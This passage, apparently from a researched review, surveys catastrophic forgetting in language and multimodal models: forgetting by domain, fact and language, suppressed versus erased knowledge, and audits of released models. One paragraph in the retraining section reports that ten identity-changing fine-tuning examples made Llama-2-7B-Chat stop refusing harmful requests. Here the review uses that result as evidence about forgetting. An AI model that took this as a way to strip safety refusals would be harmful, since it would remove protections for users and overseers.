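| Order | Average rise in bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia, CPython, Shakespeare, Bible, Reuters | 0.235 |
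| Shakespeare, Wikipedia, Reuters, CPython, Bible | 0.334 |
| Reuters, Bible, Shakespeare, CPython, Wikipedia | 0.444 |

Order seems to matter a lot, but these averages don't show whether CPython was forgotten most each time. The first result also matches that of one of the 15-domain runs to four decimal places, so it may come from that run and not be comparable with the other two.

The model is unusual because it learns through local updates instead of sending errors back through all its layers. It forgot far less than a transformer of the same size (0.15 bits per byte against 2.79), but it also predicted text much less well. A ranking of domains from this model may therefore not hold for ordinary language models.

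In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) varied the new data by training language models on mathematics, code or Korean, and measured how much the loss rose on other kinds of text. They also counted how much of the old text consists of tokens that appear fewer than 1,000 times in the new data.

| Model | Measure | Mathematics | Code | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Old text made up of rare tokens | 33.9% | 55.9% | 63.2% |
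| | Rise in loss on old text | 0.043 | 0.080 | 0.657 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Old text made up of rare tokens | 33.9% | 55.9% | 63.2% |
| | Rise in loss on old text | 0.056 | 0.083 | 0.512 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Old text made up of rare tokens | 50.6% | 52.5% | 61.3% |
| | Rise in loss on old text | 0.026 | 0.181 | 0.626 |

In all three models, forgetting rose with the share of rare tokens. This is partly because of how training changes the output layer. If the new text never uses a token, training only lowers that token's score, as happens to the older digits in a class-incremental network. Each gradient is tiny, but Adam scales every weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so tiny gradients in a constant direction produce full-sized steps.

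Han and colleagues tested this by freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients, which belong mainly to such tokens. In five models, this reduced forgetting after training on Korean by 31% to 51%, and the models learned Korean just as well. This shows that the output layer causes much of the forgetting, though most of the forgetting remained in four of the five models.

The count of rare tokens can be used to rank new datasets by risk, but not to predict how much a model will forget. For Pythia-410M, Korean has only a slightly higher share of rare tokens than code, yet training on it caused eight times as much forgetting. The comparisons also differ in learning rate and in which old texts they include.

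When the new data was a set of English instructions, freezing the whole output layer reduced forgetting by less than 3% in the two Pythia models, while freezing the feed-forward layers reduced it by 28% and 40%. Changes to different parts of the network can therefore cause a model to forget the same old text, depending on what it learns next.

### Facts and skills

Training a model on new facts can damage its knowledge of old ones while leaving its ability to answer questions intact. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked a 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 simple questions, such as which country a place is in. They repeated each question with different example questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as well known if the model was right every time and as unknown if it never was. They then fine-tuned the model on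 8,000 well-known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other well-known facts.

Accuracy on these other facts first reached 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained only well-known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the unknown facts caused the loss, not fine-tuning in general. Two larger models showed the same pattern with a somewhat smaller drop.

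In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on new facts can make a model lose facts it knew before. Kaplan and colleagues reproduced that result with the same set-up. They aim to preserve facts from pre-training, and they distinguish this from the aim of work on updating a model's knowledge, such as *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (Howard Chen and colleagues, 2024).

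The model kept the skill of answering in the right format, with 99% accuracy on the well-known facts in its training data. This does not show that skills are more durable than facts, because every pass through the data trained the model on the format but not on the test facts.

Forgetting also depended on how well the model knew a fact. Accuracy on half-known facts, which the model got right with some prompts and wrong with others, fell by about 21 points, from 64% to 43%. Accuracy on well-known facts fell by about 13 points from its level before fine-tuning. By contrast, accuracy on weakly known facts, which the model had almost never got right, hardly changed from about 16% when the training included unknown facts. It fell to 4% or 5% when the training included only well-known facts, although that training was safe for the well-known facts themselves.

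Kaplan and colleagues invented 10,000 places and assigned each to a country to find out why learning new facts damages a model's knowledge of old ones. One set of names recombined parts of real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Another used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", and two more sets lay in between. The model learned all four sets perfectly.

| New names | Similarity to real cities inside the model | Accuracy lost on real places, in points |
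|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Place-like, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Place-like, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Place-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The more closely the new names resembled real ones, the more the model forgot. With a million new facts, place-like names caused a loss of 39 points and random identifiers a loss of about 4. A lack of storage space doesn't explain this difference, because it would have made both kinds of name harmful. Replacing the countries with invented names or random labels made almost no difference, so the loss came from the place names' similarity to real ones.

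Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, much like the kernel view. The probability of forgetting an old fact is roughly

g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

Here m is the margin by which the correct answer outscores the next-best answer before training, η is the learning rate, and d is the number of dimensions in the model's internal representations. S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old subject and each new one, and g is a decreasing function. By this formula, 10,000 new facts whose subjects each overlap with the old one by 0.1 cause as much forgetting as 100 with an overlap of 1. The formula also predicts that half-known facts are more likely to be forgotten, because their margins are smaller.

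The formula ranks the four kinds of name correctly, but if we use the measured similarities as overlaps, it fails when we compare sets with different numbers of facts. A million random identifiers would then have an S about 40 times that of 10,000 place-like names, yet the identifiers caused less than half as much forgetting. Even unrelated names may have similar representations for reasons other than their meaning, and the raw similarity would then overstate how much they interfere.

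General skills from pre-training can survive the learning of new facts with little loss. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained further on new documents stayed within 0.01 of their original average accuracy on 13 general tests. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, was the only one on which any model's accuracy fell by more than 0.02. The OLMo2 models had the largest drops on that test and also learned the most new facts.

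In *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026), however, accuracy on one newly learned skill fell to zero within 20 updates of training on the next skill, unless the prompt contained a cue. How recently a model learned something may therefore matter more than whether it is a fact or a skill.

### Adding languages

Training a model on a new language harms some of its existing languages more than others. In *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, Owodunni and Kumar (2025) trained copies of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, which supports eight languages, on Swahili, Urdu or Galician. They used about the same amount of text for each copy. The table gives accuracy on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Guessing scores about 33%.

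| Language tested | Before | After Swahili | After Urdu | After Galician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54.9% | 52.9% | 49.9% | 50.9% |
| Spanish | 51.3% | 44.4% | 34.9% | 47.3% |
| Hindi | 49.0% | 34.2% | 35.8% | 33.9% |

The Spanish score fell only four points after training on Galician, a close relative, but almost to chance after training on Urdu. The Hindi score fell nearly to chance every time, even after training on Urdu, which is closely related to Hindi but uses a different script. The English score fell the least.

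Owodunni and Kumar attribute much of this pattern to scripts. Llama's tokeniser splits Urdu text into many small pieces. Qwen2.5 supports Arabic, whose script is similar to Urdu's, and it kept more of its ability in other languages after training on Urdu than after training on Swahili. That fits their explanation, though the two models differ in many other ways.

Han and colleagues' results suggest that missing tokens are a related cause of forgetting. Swahili, Urdu and Galician all use different scripts from Hindi, so training on any of them would leave out Hindi's tokens. Spanish shares an alphabet with Swahili and Galician but not with Urdu. English fits this explanation less well, since the model retained it fairly well after training on Urdu, perhaps because it had seen so much English in pre-training.

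Hindi's losses varied from test to test. On PAWS-X, a test of recognising paraphrases, the model's accuracy in Hindi fell only from 64.5% to 61.5% after training on Swahili, but to 53.0% after training on Urdu. In Thai, accuracy on a two-choice test of everyday reasoning fell by only 2.0 to 5.2 points, but it had started at 57.6%, just 7.6 points above chance, so there was little to lose.

Owodunni and Kumar also added Galician and Swahili in both orders, using a method that trains only some of the layers. On PAWS-X, Galician scored 64.2% when added second and 55.7% when added first, while Swahili scored 53.8% and 47.5% in the same positions. With only two languages, this comparison can't separate the benefit of being learned last from the effect of the language that follows.

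In speech recognition, forgetting can be nearly total. *MEUSLI* (2026) describes a model that transcribes 28 languages. Fine-tuning it on Ukrainian raised its word error rate from 4% to 90% for Spanish and from 9% to 101% for Polish. The rate can exceed 100% because it counts added words as errors. Polish did no better than Spanish even though it is much closer to Ukrainian, but accuracy had collapsed for both, so the test may have missed a difference in how quickly each was forgotten. Replaying 1,000 samples per language nearly restored the original performance.

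### Four explanations for fragile data

Models may forget some material because they learned it from few examples. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* using invented facts, such as a metal that melts when cooled. They taught Qwen3-4B one fact and then ten others. They taught each fact with either 24 different examples or a single statement in two formats, repeated many times. The table shows accuracy on the first fact after the model had learned the other ten.

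| | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| First fact repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| First fact varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples instead of repeated statements for the later facts raised accuracy on the first fact by 37.6 points on average. Using them for the first fact changed its accuracy by −2.4 points (95% confidence interval −9.2 to 4.1). How the model learned the first fact therefore mattered much less than how it learned the later ones. O'Neill and colleagues note that repeated statements also moved the weights further, so the benefit of varied examples may come from smaller updates.

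*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) found the opposite for reasoning. A model that had practised each problem with one repeated solution lost an extra 13.1 points during later training. Using a new correct solution each time prevented this extra loss. Variety in the old material may protect a reasoning skill more than it protects a single fact. But the two experiments also differ in their models, tests and later training, so we can't tell from them whether the type of material explains the different results.

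Some data may also be easier to forget because it shares little structure with other data. Hindi is the best example, since its script sets it apart from most of the other languages in Llama 3.1. But the model had also seen less Hindi than English, and none of the new languages used that script. CPython might be another example, but its early position in training and its difficulty are equally good explanations.

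Isolation can also prevent damage. In Kaplan and colleagues' work with random identifiers, new facts about these isolated names hardly disturbed the old facts. The kernel view predicts the same protection in reverse, so if a model learns the isolated names first, later training on place-like names should hardly disturb them. None of these studies has tested that order.

Overlap with what the model learns next is the best-supported explanation for why some data is forgotten more, because Kaplan and colleagues varied the overlap in steps while keeping the number of new facts, the relation and the training procedure the same. They found more forgetting with more overlap, whereas Han and colleagues found that old text suffered most when it shared the least vocabulary with the new data. These results are compatible because the two studies measured different kinds of overlap. Kaplan and colleagues'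 new questions resembled the old ones but required different answers. In Han and colleagues' experiments, a shared vocabulary meant that the model still had to produce the old tokens, so training continued to raise those tokens' scores. This agrees with Shan and colleagues' theory, in which similar inputs increase forgetting and similar rules reduce it.

The last explanation is that models lose what they learned most recently. In support of this, Feng and colleagues found that early exposure helps models retain texts about music. But they varied the timing for only one kind of material, and none of the studies in this section compares different kinds learned at the same stage. Facts from fine-tuning may seem more fragile than skills from pre-training only because the model learned them later.

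Many results fit several of these explanations. In the collapse of image generation that Wang and colleagues found, the model learned the first subject after pre-training, from few reference images, and then trained on 18 very similar tasks. O'Neill and colleagues' design separates the way a model learns a fact from the way it learns later ones, but all their facts were new to the model and none was deliberately made more isolated than the others. Researchers could test all four explanations on the same material by combining this design with Kaplan and colleagues' graded names and teaching some of the facts during pre-training.

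## Whether forgotten knowledge is erased or only no longer expressed

A model's score on an old task can fall for at least three reasons. The model may know the answer but give it in the wrong form, it may mistake the question for a different task, or it may have lost the information. Most of the comparisons so far treat a lower score as a loss of knowledge or skill, without separating these causes.

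Chen, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *SEFE*, give an example of an answer in the wrong form. A model learns to answer multiple-choice questions about images with a letter, then learns to locate objects by giving the coordinates of a box. When it sees a multiple-choice question again, it may reply with coordinates. The paper calls this superficial forgetting and contrasts it with essential forgetting, in which the format is right but the content is wrong. *Continual Instruction Tuning for Large Multimodal Models* (2023) describes a milder case. After training on captions of images that contain text, a model tended to mention writing on objects that had none, though its captions were otherwise roughly correct.

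A model can also mistake one task for another. In an example from Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, a language model learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and later to sort questions by topic. When they gave it a pair of sentences again, it answered "Health and Wellness", which is a topic. Suhas Kotha and colleagues had proposed a general explanation earlier in 2024, known as implicit task inference. A language model has to work out from the prompt which task it faces, and fine-tuning biases it towards the new task without destroying the old ability. As Sun and colleagues note, the evidence for this came from synthetic data and small transformers. In a simple version of the idea,

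P(correct) = Σ P(task | prompt) × P(correct | task, prompt)

Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time when it recognises an old task, and never when it doesn't. If it recognises the task 95% of the time, it scores about 86%. If it recognises the task only 10% of the time after fine-tuning, its score falls to 9%, although its ability at the task hasn't changed.

Researchers have three main ways to tell these cases apart: probes, changed prompts and brief retraining.

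### Probes

A probe tests whether a network's activations still separate the old classes. Researchers freeze the network, train a linear classifier on its activations for the old task's training data, and then test the classifier. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to an image network that had learned ten tasks of ten classes each. The network's accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, but a probe trained afterward still reached 64.8%. In a network four times as wide, accuracy ended at 21.2% and the probe reached 70.5%, so the extra width raised the probe's accuracy much more than the network's own accuracy.

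The two scores can differ widely even if training only shuffles the features that feed the output layer. The features still hold the same information, and a new classifier would recover all of it, but accuracy may collapse because the network still has its old output layer. A probe can therefore find information that the model can't use, and that information is effectively lost to someone who relies on the model's answers.

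A high probe score doesn't prove that the network retained what it learned. In one experiment, Davari and colleagues let the network see each example only once. Its accuracy on the first task was 18.6% just after learning it and 12.2% at the end, yet a probe of the final network reached 39.8%, more than the network had ever scored. The probe is trained on the old task's data, and later tasks can make the network's features more useful to the probe. Some of a probe's accuracy also requires very little learning in the network. In an experiment with two tasks, a probe on the first block of layers alone scored 63.5% on the old task, about the same as the whole network scored on that task after learning the second.

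Probes therefore need a baseline, such as the learning gain that Hess and colleagues used. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of unlearning, found that several methods reduced accuracy on an image class to zero while a probe could still identify the class. It treats probing as useful but incomplete, because the results should be compared with those from a network that never trained on the class. A low probe score isn't conclusive either, since a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

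### Changed prompts

If a different prompt brings the right answer back, the model can still produce it, which a probe can't show. Sun and colleagues trained four language models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, on a sequence of tasks that required written explanations. They then gave each model the opening words of a correct explanation for a forgotten task. On two tasks about pairs of sentences, the largest model needed 40% of the explanation to regain its old performance and the smallest needed 80%. But by their analysis, anything beyond the first 20% can give away information about the answer, so full recovery may only show that the models could use that information.

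In their second test, they added a meaningless string of characters to the prompt. For each task, they took 100 questions that a model had answered correctly but later got wrong, and searched for a string that would restore the right answer. They succeeded on more than 90% of the questions and concluded that the models had not lost the abilities.

That conclusion is too strong, because the search used the correct answer, or the start of a good explanation, as its target and produced a separate string for each question. When a question has only two or three possible answers, such a search might also make a model that never learned the task answer correctly. Running the same search with wrong answers as targets would show how much of the 90% is due to the search itself. One fixed change of wording that restored many different answers would be much better evidence that the knowledge remained,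 because it could not contain them all. If every prompt tried fails, the skill may still be there, since another prompt might work.

### Brief retraining

Retraining shows whether an old skill returns faster than a new one develops, but it may also teach the skill again. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* by retraining on some facts and testing on others.

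Zheng and colleagues first trained a language model from random weights on statements about 100,000 invented people, with six facts about each, such as a birthday and an employer. They taught it to answer questions about these people, and then about 20,000 new ones. Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps got nearly 100% right, and a copy from the end of the stage got 96%.

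The retraining could not have taught the model the birthdays of people left out of the retraining data, so those facts must still have been in the weights. The comparison understates the recovery, because the researchers measured the drop by the first token of each answer and the recovery by the whole answer. They call this kind of loss spurious forgetting, and argue that the model had lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply its knowledge to the task.

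The example from safety training is less convincing. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every harmful request in a test, none after fine-tuning on ten examples that changed its identity, and about 99% after further fine-tuning on ten refusals. But refusing is one general behaviour, and ten examples might be enough to teach it from scratch. The right comparison would be a model that had never had safety training.

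Although the facts survive, keeping them in use is not easy. Replaying 20% of the old questions during the last stage raised final accuracy on the original people from 11% to 77%. Without old data, Zheng and colleagues reached at best 44%, by freezing the lower layers. They locate the damage in those layers, whereas Ramasesh and colleagues traced forgetting in image networks mainly to the layers nearest the output.

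### Losses that later training reverses

Sometimes a lost ability returns while a model trains on something else. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images, on five tasks in turn: identifying birds, counting objects, answering medical questions, reading text in images and telling the time. After each task, they tested it on eight general benchmarks outside this training. When they updated the whole language model but not the image encoder, the average score was 76.4 at the start, 76.3 after bird identification, 66.4 after counting, 74.3 after medical questions, 74.1 after text reading and 66.9 after telling the time.

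| Benchmark | Before counting | After counting | After medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 67.5 | 46.4 | 63.5 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 80.4 | 66.9 | 78.4 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 87.3 | 75.9 | 84.2 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 94.8 | 83.6 | 94.7 |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 65.8 | 54.9 | 62.8 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 81.2 | 72.8 | 80.7 |
| MMStar (mixed skills) | 60.8 | 58.4 | 58.9 |
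| SeedBench (mixed skills) | 72.7 | 72.3 | 71.0 |

A model learns little about charts or school science from medical images, so most of the recovered performance can't have come from relearning. But SeedBench scores kept falling, and scores on documents and infographics recovered only about three quarters of their losses.

Zhu and colleagues suspected that training on a counting task had biased the model towards answering with numbers. They tested this by having it caption 100 ordinary images and recording, at each step, the highest probability it gave to any of 38 number tokens. Averaged over the captions, this probability rose during the counting task and fell again during the medical one. One version of the model could still recognise knitted boots in a picture, but it described them as if it had been asked to count, with the caption "There are 2 boots that are grey and orange."

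Across methods and stages of training, the number bias correlated with the benchmark average at −0.84. The bias grows and the benchmark average falls as training on counting continues, so the correlation doesn't prove that one caused the other. A better test is to restrict how training can change the output. The table below gives average results for three task orders, in percentage points.

| Part of the model trained | Gain on the task being learned | Final change on the general benchmarks |
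|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Feed-forward layers | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| Feed-forward layers, last matrix frozen | +30.5 | −2.1 |
| Attention layers | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| Image encoder | +9.6 | −10.8 |

A feed-forward layer in this model uses two matrices to detect features and a third to turn them into changes in the output. Freezing the third matrix kept almost all the learning and prevented most of the forgetting, as the output-bias explanation predicts. Freezing it also left a third fewer weights to train, which may have helped. Training only the attention layers limited forgetting in two other models as well. In Qwen2.5-VL, the benchmark scores rose by 0.6 points, whereas training the whole language model lowered them by 24.6. In LLaVA-NeXT, they fell by 7.7 points instead of 35.9.

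The average loss of 23.3 points depends heavily on which task came last. In the order described above, the model ended only 9.5 points below its starting level, so it must have ended about 30 points below on average in the other two orders. One of those ended with counting, so no later task could correct the bias.

LLaVA-NeXT is the clearest case of knowledge surviving after a model's score fell to zero. Zhu and colleagues trained only its image encoder and the projector that connects the encoder to the language model. The ScienceQA score fell from 73.2 to 11.3 after training on birds and to 0 after counting, then rose to 64.0 after the medical questions. The language model's weights never changed, so any science knowledge stored in them was there throughout.

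### Lost knowledge or a lost answer format

A loss concentrated in one benchmark may therefore reflect the answer format it requires. Chen, Cong and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a multimodal model on eight tasks in turn. At the end, it scored 61.7% on VQAv2, a set of general questions about images, but 3.0% on ScienceQA and 0% on locating objects. ScienceQA requires the letter of an option and locating objects requires coordinates, while the last two tasks in the sequence required a word or short phrase. Choosing letters at random would score far more than 3%, so the model had probably stopped giving letters. The zero for locating objects doesn't show whether the model could still find them. In a performance matrix, both scores would nevertheless look like severe forgetting.

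A score below chance is thus a warning sign, and a simple calculation can help to identify the cause:

accuracy = share of answers in a valid format × accuracy among those answers

Suppose 98% of a model's answers are valid before further training and 80% of those are correct, so its accuracy is 78%. If 30% are valid afterwards and 78% of those are correct, accuracy is 23%. The score fell by 55 points, but accuracy on the valid answers fell by only two. The questions that still get valid answers may be easier than the rest, so a researcher should also ask all the questions in a format the model currently uses, or compare the probabilities it assigns to the answer options. The same problem arises in audits of released models when a scoring program fails to find the answer in a response.

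Chen, Cong and colleagues substantially reduced superficial forgetting by rewriting 10% of each task's training examples in four other formats, so that no task taught only one way of answering. The drops in performance that remain better indicate which knowledge the model has lost.

Answer format does not explain every difference between benchmarks, however. ScienceQA, AI2D, MMStar and SeedBench are all multiple-choice, yet after training on counting, LLaVA-OneVision lost 11.2 points on ScienceQA and only 0.4 on SeedBench.

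### Two timescales of forgetting

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long a network retains knowledge it has stopped expressing. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar, so they knew every rule the networks had learned. The grammar starts from one of 24 symbols and replaces it with a pair of symbols from the level below. It then replaces each of those in the same way, producing a sequence of 16 tokens after four levels. In the main experiment, each symbol had six possible pairs, which worked like synonyms. No two symbols shared a pair, so each pair identified the symbol it stood for.

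A network with 12.6 million weights learned the grammar over a million steps of predicting the next token. Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol, so it had nothing new to learn. Similarly, a person who stopped hearing half of all synonyms might stop using those words long before they stopped understanding them.

They followed three measures during fine-tuning:

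- Use is the share of rules in the network's own sequences that are deleted ones. It fell early, from 50% to nearly zero.
- Similarity compares the network's activations for a sequence x with those for x′, in which a deleted pair replaces its kept synonym. It equals (1/d) × the average of h(x) · h(x′), where h is the list of d standardised activations. It stayed close to 1, meaning that the network treated the two pairs alike, until training had run for orders of magnitude more steps. It then fell towards the value for pairs with different meanings.
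- Understanding is the loss on a final token that follows the kept rules, after a context that contains deleted ones. It stayed near the best possible value until similarity began to fall, and then got worse.

The last measure avoids the main weakness of a probe, because it shows the network using the information in its own predictions.

The deleted rules disappeared from the network's output level by level, starting with the pairs of tokens at the bottom. The rules at level ℓ took a time roughly proportional to k^(ℓ/2) to disappear, where k is the number of pairs kept for each symbol. With three pairs kept, the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one. But the representations of different levels began to change at about the same time.

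The two kinds of forgetting also respond differently to the learning rate η. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, Adam moves each weight about ηt in t steps. If the gradient's direction fluctuates randomly, many steps cancel out and the distance is only about η√t. Moving a weight a distance D therefore takes D/η steps in the first case and (D/η)² in the second. Changes in behaviour followed the first formula and changes in representations followed the second, so tripling the learning rate made the behaviour change three times sooner and the representations nine times sooner. A high learning rate thus shortens the period in which knowledge is suppressed but still intact.

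Luo and colleagues infer that a consistent gradient suppresses the behaviour, while random variation between batches slowly erodes the representations. To check this, they changed the loss to ignore any wrong token whose probability was less than about 1/3,000 of the top token's. The network then stopped suppressing the deleted rules further, but their representations decayed on the same schedule. Pulling the weights strongly enough towards their pre-trained values preserved the representations for the whole run, but the network still didn't use the deleted rules. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, could make the representations disappear sooner.

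The same experiments show how changed prompts and retraining can mislead. Given the first half of a sequence that contained deleted rules, the network recognized those rules but completed the sequence almost entirely with kept ones. A researcher relying on prompts might have concluded that the deleted rules were gone. Slow relearning is not proof of erasure either, because relearning slowed down while a probe could still read the representations almost perfectly. The network first had to undo a growing suppression. In this test, run with a single random seed, the network took longer to relearn the bottom-level rules than a network with random weights took to learn them, even when the rules' representations were intact.

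### When the representations are lost

After long enough fine-tuning, the knowledge is erased. In the grammar experiment, a network that had passed the slow stage could no longer interpret contexts with deleted rules. It relearned the rules of the three lower levels more slowly than a new network learned them, and kept a head start only at the top level.

In natural language, the slow stage began surprisingly early. Luo and colleagues trained a model with 34 million weights on passages that switched at random between English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100. To track its representations, they compared its activations for sentences in their normal order with its activations for the same words shuffled. After about 100 steps, the activations for normal and shuffled French became more alike, which suggests that the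 model was losing the meaning of the sentences. Around the same point, a relevant French context began to help the model less in predicting the next French sentence, and in the end it helped hardly more than an irrelevant one.

Retraining on both languages confirmed the loss. A model that had trained on English for 100 steps recovered its French almost at once. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed nearly as much retraining as a model that had never seen French. Based on the reported settings, 100 steps is about 3.3 million tokens, or 0.1% of the pre-training data. Results were similar when the fine-tuning was on French instead, and with English and Turkish. However, there was only one fine-tuning run for each language, and the models were small. In two larger models that had learned to write code in a single style, the two timescales separated only in some cases.

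Facts about people lasted much longer in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, where 96% of the tested facts were recoverable after a stage of tens of thousands of steps. The learning rate may explain part of the difference, since it started at a twelfth of the rate in the bilingual experiment, and slow drift depends on the square of the learning rate. The two studies also tested different kinds of knowledge, and isolated facts about people may persist in weights that no longer support a whole language. Luo and colleagues mainly studied training that narrows what a model sees. When they replaced some of the grammar's rules with new ones, the network had to relearn parts of the structure, and their probe could not establish whether the old rules had been completely lost.

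## What released language models lost in later training

Most of the experiments so far used small models, short training runs or artificial data. Developers of language models train for longer and on broader data, and many publish checkpoints from before and after a stage of training. Harmon and colleagues compared such checkpoints for almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks divided into nearly 100 subjects. They found much less forgetting than laboratory work on task sequences had reported.

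### Losses by category

Harmon and colleagues grouped the subjects into nine categories, and the table covers the eight they tested in all models. Each cell gives the share of questions that went from right to wrong, then the ceiling in brackets, then the share that went from wrong to right, all in percentage points after the chance correction. The first three models started from base models and the last from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

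| Category | More pre-training on code (Qwen2.5-Coder-7B) | Instruction tuning (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | Reasoning training (QwQ-32B) | Code-reasoning data (Nemotron, 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 9.0 (60.8), +13.8 | 5.4 (60.8), +17.5 | 3.2 (79.5), +8.9 | 22.1 (76.9), +5.2 |
| Culture | 10.9 (64.8), +10.0 | 16.5 (64.8), +5.2 | 15.7 (78.9), +2.9 | 21.8 (45.3), +5.1 |
| Logic | 9.5 (52.5), +9.7 | 8.4 (52.5), +14.6 | 2.8 (74.4), +11.8 | 14.3 (60.4), +13.7 |
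| Knowledge | 6.0 (58.4), +5.4 | 15.0 (58.4), +7.5 | 13.2 (69.4), +9.0 | 11.9 (52.5), +5.0 |
| Language | 8.4 (45.1), +7.6 | 9.2 (45.1), +8.3 | 7.9 (60.2), +9.7 | 21.2 (48.3), +4.9 |
| Liberal arts | 7.0 (74.2), +2.2 | 6.6 (74.2), +5.7 | 3.1 (81.9), +6.3 | 19.4 (73.0), +4.3 |
| Mathematics | 7.4 (47.3), +3.2 | 4.2 (47.3), +19.0 | 1.5 (64.4), +22.5 | 16.6 (67.3), +10.4 |
| Science and technology | 5.9 (56.5), +2.8 | 5.4 (56.5), +11.9 | 2.2 (69.7), +13.8 | 18.2 (65.2), +5.2 |

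Further pre-training on code caused some forgetting in every category, and no category dominated. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, from 3 to 32 billion weights, the total loss was 6.8, 7.6, 8.0 and 6.4 points. The loss did not fall steadily with size, but the larger models had more to lose, and as a share of that ceiling the loss fell from 13% to 9%. A 7-billion-weight model with further pre-training on mathematics lost more, 12.9 points overall and 20.0 in liberal arts.

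Instruction tuning and reasoning training had a more uneven effect. Models lost the most in culture and knowledge but improved in mathematics and logic. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern after instruction tuning. It lost 25.3 of a possible 79.1 points in culture and 20.6 of 60.8 in knowledge, while in mathematics it gained 19.3 points and lost 7.3.

The category names are broader than the tests in them. "Culture" consists of two tests, one on whether sentences about sport are plausible and one on recommending films. "Knowledge" includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories. Harmon and colleagues also grouped subjects partly by whether their scores moved in similar ways, which makes the categories look more different from each other than categories fixed in advance would.

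Some of the gain in mathematics may come from differences in the prompts. Harmon and colleagues gave the base models a few worked examples and the tuned models none. Seven of the nine mathematics tests came from MMLU, where the base models also had to answer without reasoning first, while the tuned models could reason step by step.

Knowledge and culture, the categories with the two heaviest losses, changed differently over two stages of training in one line of models. After correction for guessing, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.4% in knowledge. The score fell to 52.5% after instruction tuning, then rose to 66.6% in OpenThinker3, which other developers made by training the instruction-tuned model on worked reasoning. Such training is unlikely to have retaught lost facts, so the first drop was probably in large part a failure to express knowledge the model still had. In culture, the score fell from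 64.8% to 45.3% after instruction tuning, then to 23.3% in OpenThinker3. A change of prompt can't explain the second drop in culture, since both models were given the same prompt, but the drop was measured on only two tests.

### Narrow data and missing answers

Training on code reasoning lowered the scores of the Nemotron model in the table by 11.9 to 22.1 points in every category. A version with 14 billion weights lost 14.9 points overall. Harmon and colleagues read the answers and found that part of this loss came from formatting. When the options were numbers, the models gave a number instead of the letter next to it, and they often put the answer inside Python code, where the scoring program could not find it.

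OpenMath2, a model with 8 billion weights trained on mathematics, is an even more suspicious case. It lost 28.8 of a possible 54.5 points, and in mathematics it lost 17.1 and gained only 6.9. A model that fails mathematics questions after training on mathematics has more likely stopped answering in the required form than forgotten the subject. The prompt also affects how much forgetting a test shows. When Harmon and colleagues tested the Qwen2.5-Coder models without worked examples, forgetting looked large, but most of it disappeared when they added the examples.

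At the other extreme, INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model trained by reinforcement learning, lost 1.3 points and gained 1.4. Harmon and colleagues suspect this training hardly changed the model. If so, these figures roughly estimate the method's noise for strong models, and we should ignore losses of a point or two in models of that size.

An audit of released models can't isolate causes, because developers chose different data, numbers of steps and learning rates, and any of these could explain why one model lost more than another. Nearly all the models descend from Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1, and all date from 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks are multiple-choice, so they don't test long answers, conversations or tool use.

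### A controlled audit from 2026

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (*CapTrack*, 2026) covered some of these gaps by doing the training themselves. They took seven released models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 4 to 80 billion weights, and trained each with the same settings on a mixture of general and legal or medical data. They then tested the models on 52 measures of behaviour and knowledge. Instruction tuning lowered scores by an average of 12.7% from the original model's. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two given responses, lowered them by about 2.5%, and matching the training data between the methods made little difference.

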